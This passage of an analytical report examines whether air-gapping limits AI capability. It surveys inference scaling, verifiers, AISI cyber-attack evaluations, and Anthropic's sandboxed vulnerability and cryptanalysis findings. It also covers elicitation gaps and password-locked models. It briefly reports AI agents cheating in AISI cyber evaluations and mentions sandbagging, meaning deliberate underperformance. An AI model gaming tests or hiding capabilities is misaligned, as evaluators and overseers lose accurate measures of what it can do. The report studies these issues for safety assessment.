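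*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that sampling alone can't close this gap in general. Suppose one of ten possible actions is a mistake, and a model proposes all ten equally often regardless of which one is the mistake. You couldn't tell from even a million samples which action to avoid. That information has to come from another source, such as running the code, checking the proof or asking a reviewer who knows something relevant.

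The verifier can also be wrong. Suppose a test program passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If p is 0.01, then out of 10,000 attempts it will pass all 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right only about a third of the time. More attempts make a pass more likely, but they don't improve that fraction. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier work that found this kind of ceiling on programming problems, where the best number of attempts was often small.

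### Models that check their own work

A model that could judge its own answers would have a verifier even behind an air gap. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether a model could do this by having it answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again. In a separate version, they used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping when right |
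|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without outside help, reviewing made the answers worse. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. The results in the last column are partly an artefact of the method, which prevents right answers from being changed. On a multiple-choice test like the common-sense one, learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates an option. Having several copies of a model criticise one another scored 83.0% on school maths with nine responses, while a plain vote with the same number scored 88.2%.

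Later work was more encouraging. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the chains of thought of several open-weight models and let them continue. The models often recovered, either by pointing out the error or by working around it without mentioning it. Even models not specially trained in long reasoning could do this. Fixing a slip in the middle of a calculation may be easier than deciding whether a finished answer is right.

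Developers can also train models to judge finished work. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to declare it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Their training went roughly like this:

1. Experts scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof and predict its score.
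2. A verifier could earn full marks by predicting the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws in a critique were real, and added its judgement to the verifier's reward.
3. They trained a proof writer to follow each proof with a critique of its own. In the reward, the proof had a weight of 0.76 and the accuracy of the critique 0.24, so admitting an error paid better than hiding it.

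For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, producing 4,096 critiques. It used these to rewrite the best proofs, and repeated the cycle until a proof passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. This is good evidence that reflection can add a lot on a sealed machine with no tools, because one model did all the writing and checking in ordinary mathematical prose. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported a perfect score for a Chinese company's model in July 2026, a year after the best AI entries had scored 35 out of 42.

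Other evidence suggests that much of what looks like reflection adds little. *First Try Matters* (2025) measured the accuracy of a model's first answer separately from any improvement through later reflection. For two open-weight models, further reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) raised accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 percentage points through better first answers, but by only 0.1 and 0.3 points through better reflection. Most of the reflection confirmed the model's first answer.

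*Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested eight models on a more open-ended task that included writing new trick questions without copying existing ones. All of the models improved somewhat after reviewing their failures, but across 567 attempts at reflection they repeated the same kind of failure 85% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini once restated the rule against copying and then chose a well-known question. Models trained to reason did no better than the others.

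These results are compatible if self-checking is a skill that needs its own training. Shao and colleagues rewarded accurate criticism directly because they had found that rewarding correct final answers did not reliably teach a model to recognise a bad proof. Proofs also have an unusually clear standard of correctness. Training the same skill for laboratory plans seems harder, because even experts may not know whether a plan will work until they try it.

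### Fifty million tokens

Agents that can run programs don't have to rely on their own judgement. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the AI Security Institute in March 2026, measured how much extra computing helps them. It allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

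The average run at this limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. An organisation with the hardware to run a large model behind an air gap could therefore probably afford many such runs, which matters for any plan to limit computing as a safeguard.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, extended the comparison to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two tests of software work. Larger budgets improved it by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. The institute also estimated a time horizon for cyber tasks, which is the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A test with a small budget can therefore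 make a model look much less capable than it is.

AISI found that an agent spends thousands of tokens on a job that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour and billions on one that would take a week. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) explains why overall success rises so smoothly as the computing budget grows. Successful runs on any one task tend to need similar amounts of computing, so an agent usually fails with much less than that and has a good chance with much more. Each increase in the budget therefore brings another group of tasks within reach. Many short runs can't replace a long one, just as a hundred people working for five minutes each, without speaking to one another, won't finish a job that takes a day.

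Long runs have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared them with independent attempts using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If one set has ten times as many independent attempts as another, it is ten times as likely to contain the best attempt overall, so independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents beat that rate at small budgets, but all of them fell below it at the largest. Once a run has enough tokens to finish the task, the rest may be better used on new attempts, provided that something can pick out the best one.

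The gains were most striking on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, and raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. This required no special skill from the operator. Newer models also did better with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps. A version of Claude Mythos Preview has since completed both attacks from start to finish.

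These figures may overstate what a sealed system can do. Agents in at least some of AISI's cyber tests had internet access. In July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may have come from gaming the test. Most importantly, the target was inside the simulation with the agent, which could try an attack, see it fail and try another. An isolated model helping someone to attack a real company has no target to practise on unless the user builds a copy of the company's network inside the barrier.

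### With local tools and without any

Most of AISI's tests gave agents a command line and other programs, so they are better evidence about network-free systems than about tool-free ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used tests with and without such tools. They ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five tests, with five attempts per task in each of two conditions. The models learned whether each submitted answer was right in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other.

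Two of the tests allowed no tools: Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many academic fields, and the hard part of HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from each test's usual level (the upper end of the usual range, where practice varies) to the largest in the study.

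| Test | Tools | Increase in tokens | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | None | 64,000 to 5 million | 8.3 points | 15.5 points |
| HealthBench | None | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | Command line, Python | 1 million to 10 million | 11.4 points | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Command line, Python | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
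| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Command line, Python | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software tests are consistent with AISI's figure of 25%. That figure starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, and the usual budgets for these tests are already much larger.

Without tools, all six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, perhaps because the test depends mainly on medical knowledge, or because of how the researchers ran and graded it. On Humanity's Last Exam, also without tools, extra computing helped, and helped nearly twice as much when the models had feedback. A sealed model without tools would not normally get that feedback, because it comes from someone who already has the answers. On FrontierMath, where the models could run their own calculations, being told whether they were right made almost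 no difference.

Even the gains without feedback may be overstated, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, while a user who doesn't know the answer would have to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a right answer kept it. Being able to run the code probably helped them recognise that it was right.

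The same caution applies to parallel attempts, because their benefit also varies by benchmark. Splitting the largest budget among ten attempts raised success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. These figures count a question as solved if any attempt is correct, so they assume a perfect verifier. Ten short attempts began to outperform one long attempt at a budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and more than 9 million on FrontierMath.

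The study does not fully isolate the effect of tools, because the researchers didn't run the same questions with and without them. A mathematics problem and a medical conversation differ in many ways besides tool use. FrontierMath also supplied only 12 problems, so a single problem can noticeably change its average.

### When more reasoning makes answers worse

Extra reasoning helps least when the model lacks a fact it needs. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 models factual questions without tools and varied how long they reasoned. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Other models became more willing to guess. When OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer about one set of questions,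 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined to answer.

In one case, gpt-oss-20b had to recall when a scientist received an honour. It gave up when it did little reasoning, but with more it went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Its reasoning referred to a CV and a website that it couldn't open.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Calderon and colleagues that reasoning helps models recall facts they already encode. But that study compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared more reasoning with less. Some reasoning can help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but the data processing inequality implies that further tokens can't supply a fact it hasn't stored.

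Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate on easy questions. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned briefly, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The models kept trying to use every number in the question.

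The failures depended on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 was fairly steady on the fruit question, and it improved with a larger budget when the distractions were pieces of code. None of the models got worse on standard arithmetic tests. Confusion may also explain part of the effect. The drop for R1 comes from ranking five answers to the same question by length, and an answer may be long because the model was already confused. On logic puzzles, several models improved with larger budgets, although most did worse on the attempts that happened to be longest.

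These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may be less affected by such distractions. But longer reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that a sealed system will catch a mistake, since it may reinforce the mistake instead. A compiler or test program will reject the same faulty code no matter how confident the model has become.

### Which verifiers fit inside the barrier

AISI found that extra computing helped most where agents could check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, cyber-security and mathematics. The tools for this, such as compilers, tests and proof checkers, are ordinary files that someone can copy onto a machine before sealing it, and they work as well there as they did online. A sealed system therefore gains most from extra computing on problems whose checking tools can be copied in beforehand.

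The best verifiers also show where an attempt went wrong. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If the verifier checks only the finished result, the model needs 1,024 attempts at the whole task on average. If it checks every step, the model needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. A compiler that reports an error on line 40 comes close to checking every step, whereas a chemical process that yields nothing at the end gives little indication of which step failed.

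Simulators fall between a test program and the real world. A copy of a company's network can test an attack, and a physics program can test a design, but only as far as they match what they simulate. Any mismatch can let wrong answers pass, like the faulty test program that passes 2% of them, and running the simulator more often will not fix the mismatch.

In much of biology and chemistry, the user has to test the model's proposals in a laboratory outside the barrier. If each proposal has a 1% chance of working, she will need to test 100 of them on average, which takes almost two years at one test a week. If longer reasoning raises the chance to 10%, she will need only ten weeks on average. Generating another thousand proposals would not help her, because she already has more than she can test.

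## Discoveries made inside sandboxes

Programs stored on a local disk can check results in software and mathematics, and in 2026 AI companies used such programs to let models search for new results. Their reports provide a test of two premises in the argument against relying on isolation. The first is that reasoning can turn stored facts into usable capability without a connection, and the second is that a useful system has to deliver its answers to people.

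### A program, its source code and a short prompt

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described how Anthropic searched for unknown security flaws that spring. For each target, the researchers started a container with no link to the internet or to other systems, and put the program and its source code inside. They then gave Claude Mythos Preview a paragraph of instructions that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. A typical run went like this:

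1. The model read the code and guessed where a flaw might be.
2. It ran the program to test the guess, sometimes adding diagnostic code or using a debugger, and repeated this as often as it needed to.
3. It reported either that it had found nothing, or that it had found a flaw. In the second case it added steps for reproducing the flaw and a demonstration exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it.

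Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those it had rated most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important. In almost every case, no person intervened after the first prompt.

About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen problems, the most serious of which was 27 years old. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so the fair price is the cost of the whole search. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that many video services depend on, cost about $10,000. One flaw they found had survived 16 years of human review and automated testing, although Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

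The researchers looked for unknown flaws partly because a model cannot have memorised one. Mythos Preview's general knowledge of programming and of how programs go wrong came from its weights, and the facts about each program came from the disk. The model therefore had everything it needed inside the sandbox, but had to work out the answer from it.

Most of the flaws were errors in how a program handles memory. A standard tool detects these so reliably that the researchers had not yet seen a false alarm in the FFmpeg work. The tool can't measure how serious a flaw is, so Anthropic paid security professionals to review 198 of the reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic sends its reviewers the flaws that look most serious, so agreement might be lower on the rest.

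To be useful, a system has to report the flaws it finds in these runs, because a maintainer can't fix a flaw without knowing what it is. The same report would also help an attacker. When Carlini and colleagues published their account, more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so they withheld nearly all the details. For some flaws they published only a hash, a short code calculated from the full document. The hash doesn't reveal anything about the flaw, but once the document is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April.

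It is less clear how much skill a recipient needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious kind of flaw overnight, and had a complete, working exploit by the morning. This is an anecdote with no count of failed attempts, and in at least one case the model found a flaw but could not build a working exploit for it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users outside Anthropic still relied heavily on people to direct the models and validate their output.

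### How large the gain was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used public evidence to test the sceptical reading of the April results, that Anthropic spent a lot of money and found what any good model would have found. It treated finding flaws and developing exploits as separate abilities.

Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. In Anthropic's own tests, Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

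The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for the search, and a funded search with an older model might have produced much of the same rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably comes more from making fewer false reports and judging severity more accurately than from finding flaws that other models would miss.

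If older models could have found many of the same flaws, the ability is more widespread than Anthropic's announcement suggested, and that does not help the case for isolation. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models, which anyone can run offline, can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's claim doesn't show that the small models match Mythos Preview.

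### Two attacks on cryptography

In July the company moved from flaws in programs to flaws in the mathematics that programs rely on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two results, both from Mythos Preview. One concerns HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). Its designers meant it to be post-quantum, meaning secure even against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review at NIST, the American standards institute. The other concerns AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. The standard version with a 128-bit key uses ten rounds of scrambling, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has.

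| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents had | Python, the mathematical program Sage, published papers on cryptography | The cipher's code, a test program, three papers, notes from earlier agents |
| Time to the result | About 60 hours, including checks | About a week |
| Cost of running the model | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Human direction | Occasional project management | A few short prompts |
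| Effect | Keys must double in length to stay as secure | 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack |
| Main check | Running the attack | Proofs and small-scale experiments, over nearly a month |

Neither result threatens anything in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the AES attack does not break the full cipher. Even against seven rounds, the attack requires 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice to be encrypted under the secret key, far more than any real computer could process.

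The HAWK attack built on a proof by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make the secret key much easier to recover (The Hacker News, 2026). They did not think this endangered HAWK at the time, because nobody had a symmetry of the right kind. One of Anthropic's agents considered the idea and rejected it as unworkable. A second agent found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly advised on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use.

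The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The scheme's designers had provided that version as a target for code-breakers, and the larger versions they proposed for real use remain impractical to attack. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) sets out the mathematics. According to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026), an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of its announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 12 hours after that. The designers had known of the attack since June, so they had longer to consider it than those times suggest.

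Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) describes the AES work in more detail. It is an edited record of the run that produced the central idea. The agent had 24 hours and 30 processor cores. Its test program encrypted data under a secret key and checked guesses at all or part of the key, but only 16 times, so the agent could not search by trial and error. The disk also held a table of the best known attacks and the proofs, notes and criticisms of earlier agents. Those agents had tried about 200 variations on established methods without beating the best known attacks. The new agent's task was to invent a different kind of attack on a six-round version of AES, and later runs developed its idea into the seven-round attack. Mythos Preview rewrote the record for clarity, so it is weaker evidence of how the idea arose than the raw log would be.

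The model wrote a billion tokens in total, ten times the largest token budget in AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. People contributed little of the mathematics, but they kept the work going. In the first runs, the agents declared the problem hopeless, and most of the researcher's messages urged them to keep looking for something worth publishing. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) also points out that the model did not decide to study AES or to publish anything. People chose the target, built the system and took responsibility for the result.

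### Whether the cryptography agents had a connection

Anthropic describes the HAWK environment as sandboxed and says the agents could consult published work, but it does not say whether they read the papers from a disk or over a network. For the AES run, the announcement does not mention network access. The resources the agent listed at the start were all local, and the three papers were PDF files. This is consistent with a run without a network, but a list of supplied resources can't prove that nothing else was available. Neither result should therefore count as a confirmed discovery by an isolated system.

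It is unclear whether the HAWK agents searched for papers online, but this probably matters little here, because an agent would use the internet mainly to find literature, and some of that was already on the disk. If they did search, cutting the connection would have stopped them, but a well-chosen folder of files would have made up for most of the loss.

### A week to find and a month to check

The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on the small version, so anyone can test it by seeing whether it recovers a key. Nobody can do this for the AES attack, which needs at least 2⁸⁹ operations. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, had to build up confidence in other ways:

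- They proved that the right key would always pass the attack's main test, and used the proof-checking language Lean to verify that wrong keys would nearly always fail it.
- They checked the second property again by working through every case in small instances.
- They ran the whole attack on a miniature cipher with the same structure as AES. Brute force could break that cipher in about 17 million tries, so the exercise was useful only as a check.
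- They timed the basic operations of the old and new attacks on a real computer, to see whether the claimed saving was genuine.

The two researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours over nearly a month on the checks and the paper, whereas the model had needed a week. Anthropic was quicker to trust a later result, an attack on a weakened version of the cipher LEA, because the attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

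The cryptographer Matthew Green, commenting the day after the July announcement, saw verification as the new bottleneck. In his experience, models had become good at producing real results but were still better at producing misleading results that look real. He thought this often made human attention more necessary than before. A machine-checked proof only partly solves this problem, because its value depends on whether the theorem means what people think it means, and judging that often takes an expert. Green also noted that the HAWK attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. It applied tools that specialists already had, but more thoroughly, much as Swanson used published medical articles.

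His warning implies a limit on what a person could get from a sealed system. Suppose a model writes 20 apparent attacks on a cipher and only one is real. A person who can run them can identify the real one by evening, but if each needs a month of expert study, checking all 20 would take more than a year and a half.

### Weaknesses that nobody has described

The public knows least about the findings with the most serious consequences. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the mathematics itself is flawed, the problem existed long before any AI model found it. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards.

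On 2 December, ONCD, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the three agencies that lead the American government's work on cyber-security, announced that AI companies had disclosed to the government discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods, partly because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A weakness that becomes practical to exploit in five years could therefore still expose messages sent today. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quoted a mathematician who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and also urged organisations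 to switch faster.

Few people know how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards. They also hadn't explained whether the findings break those standards or only weaken their underlying assumptions. (Many people confused these findings with separate, theoretical papers that Anthropic had recently published on the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards.) The public clues conflict. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quoted Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods, could be at risk. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in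 *Feds*, found that the NSA's guidance still allowed RSA with longer keys as a stopgap, which would be strange advice if RSA had been completely broken. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, consulted experts, who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

The companies have not disclosed what tools or papers the models had, whether the models had a network connection, what the researchers contributed or how anyone checked the results. The December findings are therefore much better evidence of how people try to contain a dangerous answer they hold than of what an isolated model can do, about which they provide almost no evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They strengthened the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping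 with new attacks and tightened security around the most capable models. They also brought forward their own systems' move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Network isolation could be part of the extra security around the models. The other measures deal with people, information and the systems that the weaknesses would expose. Secrecy protects only temporarily, because another laboratory with a strong enough model could work out a mathematical weakness without stealing anything. The two companies noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Migrating the exposed systems is the more lasting remedy, because fewer systems would be vulnerable if someone rediscovered the weakness.

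From the announcement alone, anyone searching for weaknesses in widely used cryptography now knows that there is something to find, just as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment knew that a nuclear weapon could be built. The companies accepted that risk, presumably because they could not persuade the rest of the world to replace its encryption without giving a reason.

### From these cases to other dangers

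Only the April tests definitely took place without a network, but they are enough to show that a model can produce dangerous findings without live internet access. By Anthropic's count, they produced thousands of serious findings, so the result does not depend on a single run.

The agents in these sandboxes had more to work with than the model's weights. The April agents could run the program they were studying, and the cryptography agents could test their ideas by calculation. Without those tools, Mythos Preview might still have suspected many of the same flaws, but it could not have weeded out its mistakes. People also chose what went into each sandbox, so an operator who wants a sealed machine to be less capable can leave out the debugger, the papers or the source code. Leaving out the source code may not be enough, because Carlini and colleagues also had the model work offline on closed-source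 commercial programs, and it produced exploits for some of them.

The choice of field also makes the models look more capable than they would in fields where results are harder to check. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to confirm, and HAWK was broken quickly because the attack could be tested by running it. A proposed change to a virus or a route to a toxic chemical can't be confirmed by running a program and seeing it crash. The seven-round AES attack is probably a closer guide to such fields than the software flaws are, though checking it still took only proofs and computers.

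Anthropic also gives no success rate for the cryptography. It mentions smaller gains against several other algorithms, but not how many searches failed. None of these projects ran the same task both with and without a network connection, so they can't show how much isolation limited the model.

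## Measuring what a model can do with and without a network

The direct way to measure how much isolation limits a model is to give it the same tasks with and without a network connection and compare the scores. But both scores depend on how the testers set the model up, and either can fall well short of what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, argues that unless researchers report how they elicited a model's capabilities, their claims about those capabilities apply only to the configuration they tested.

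### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, such as better prompts, access to a command line, picking the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The elicitation gap is whatever the testers failed to bring out:

elicitation gap = best achievable score at a stated budget − measured score

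The definition has to include a budget for tokens, further training and staff time, because with unlimited money someone could train the model to do almost anything. Since nobody knows the best achievable score, testers can never show that no gap remains, although finding a better set-up shows that there was one.

Part of the gap can come from the wording of a prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Token limits also contribute to the gap. When McFadyen and colleagues raised them far above the usual level, all six models they tried on command-line tasks were still improving at the largest budget, as were all ten in a set of hacking challenges. They also found that newer models usually make better use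 of large budgets, so a test with a fixed limit may underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

The scaffolding around the model can matter just as much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of real software problems with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. The evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolding for two of the models it tested and less on the others, and treats its measurements as lower bounds. Testers can also fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples), which may bring out abilities that no prompt has.

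Finally, a model may score low because it doesn't try. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the researchers trained it not to refuse and gave it extra training in biology, it beat the human experts' baseline. Refusals also affect ordinary benchmarks. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, found that Anthropic's safeguards passed about 8% of its test tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the published result partly measured a different model. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

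### Closing the gap on a sealed machine

None of these remedies needs a network connection. A better prompt is a few lines of text, and scaffolding is a program that fits on a portable drive. Fine-tuning takes the weights, some examples and a computer. A laboratory might test a sealed model in January and measure a score of 40%. By June, someone who has learned a better technique from work on public models could carry it in and get 55% with the same weights and the same air gap. Operators can keep new software out, but they can't easily stop a user from learning to write better prompts.

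Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first broad attempt to measure such gains. Points on one benchmark aren't comparable with points on another, so they converted each gain into training compute. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C, where C is the compute used to train a model that has the technique and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it. For example, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was above 20.

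Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and further training for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Few of them depend on the internet, as the last column of this table shows.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Needs the internet in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Yes |
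| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of tests, less on others | None | No |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | No |
| Training a verifier to choose among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | No |
| Retrieving similar text from a stored collection | Over 43 on one test of predicting text, less on others | Under 3.3% | No, if the collection is on the disk |

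The figures are rough and now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and a large gain on one test may not carry over to others. Gains from different techniques also don't simply multiply when combined. Since 2023, developers have built several of these techniques into their models, most obviously step-by-step reasoning, so a current model's ordinary score already includes much of the gain they once added. The low cost is probably the more durable finding, because it means many people besides the developer can close a gap.

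### Models with a password

With an ordinary model, testers can't tell how much they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models with a hidden ability of known size. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it performs well when tested, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt that supplies the capability itself doesn't count, so a model that can translate only with a French dictionary in its prompt doesn't possess the ability to translate French. The coding experiment went like this:

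1. The researchers took a capable model with 7 billion parameters and a much weaker one with 1 billion.
2. They trained the capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the weak model.
3. They tried to restore its performance by further training, without using the password.
4. They compared the result with its score when it had the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on others, sometimes even when those abilities were locked with a different password.

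Training the model on example answers worked less well when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them closely, and adding more examples didn't help. If testers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, they could reward the model for giving them. This usually recovered most of the ability, as long as the poor examples used at the start weren't too poor. The need for good examples or reliable grading is a worrying limit for tests of very capable models, because nobody can provide either for an ability that exceeds every expert's.

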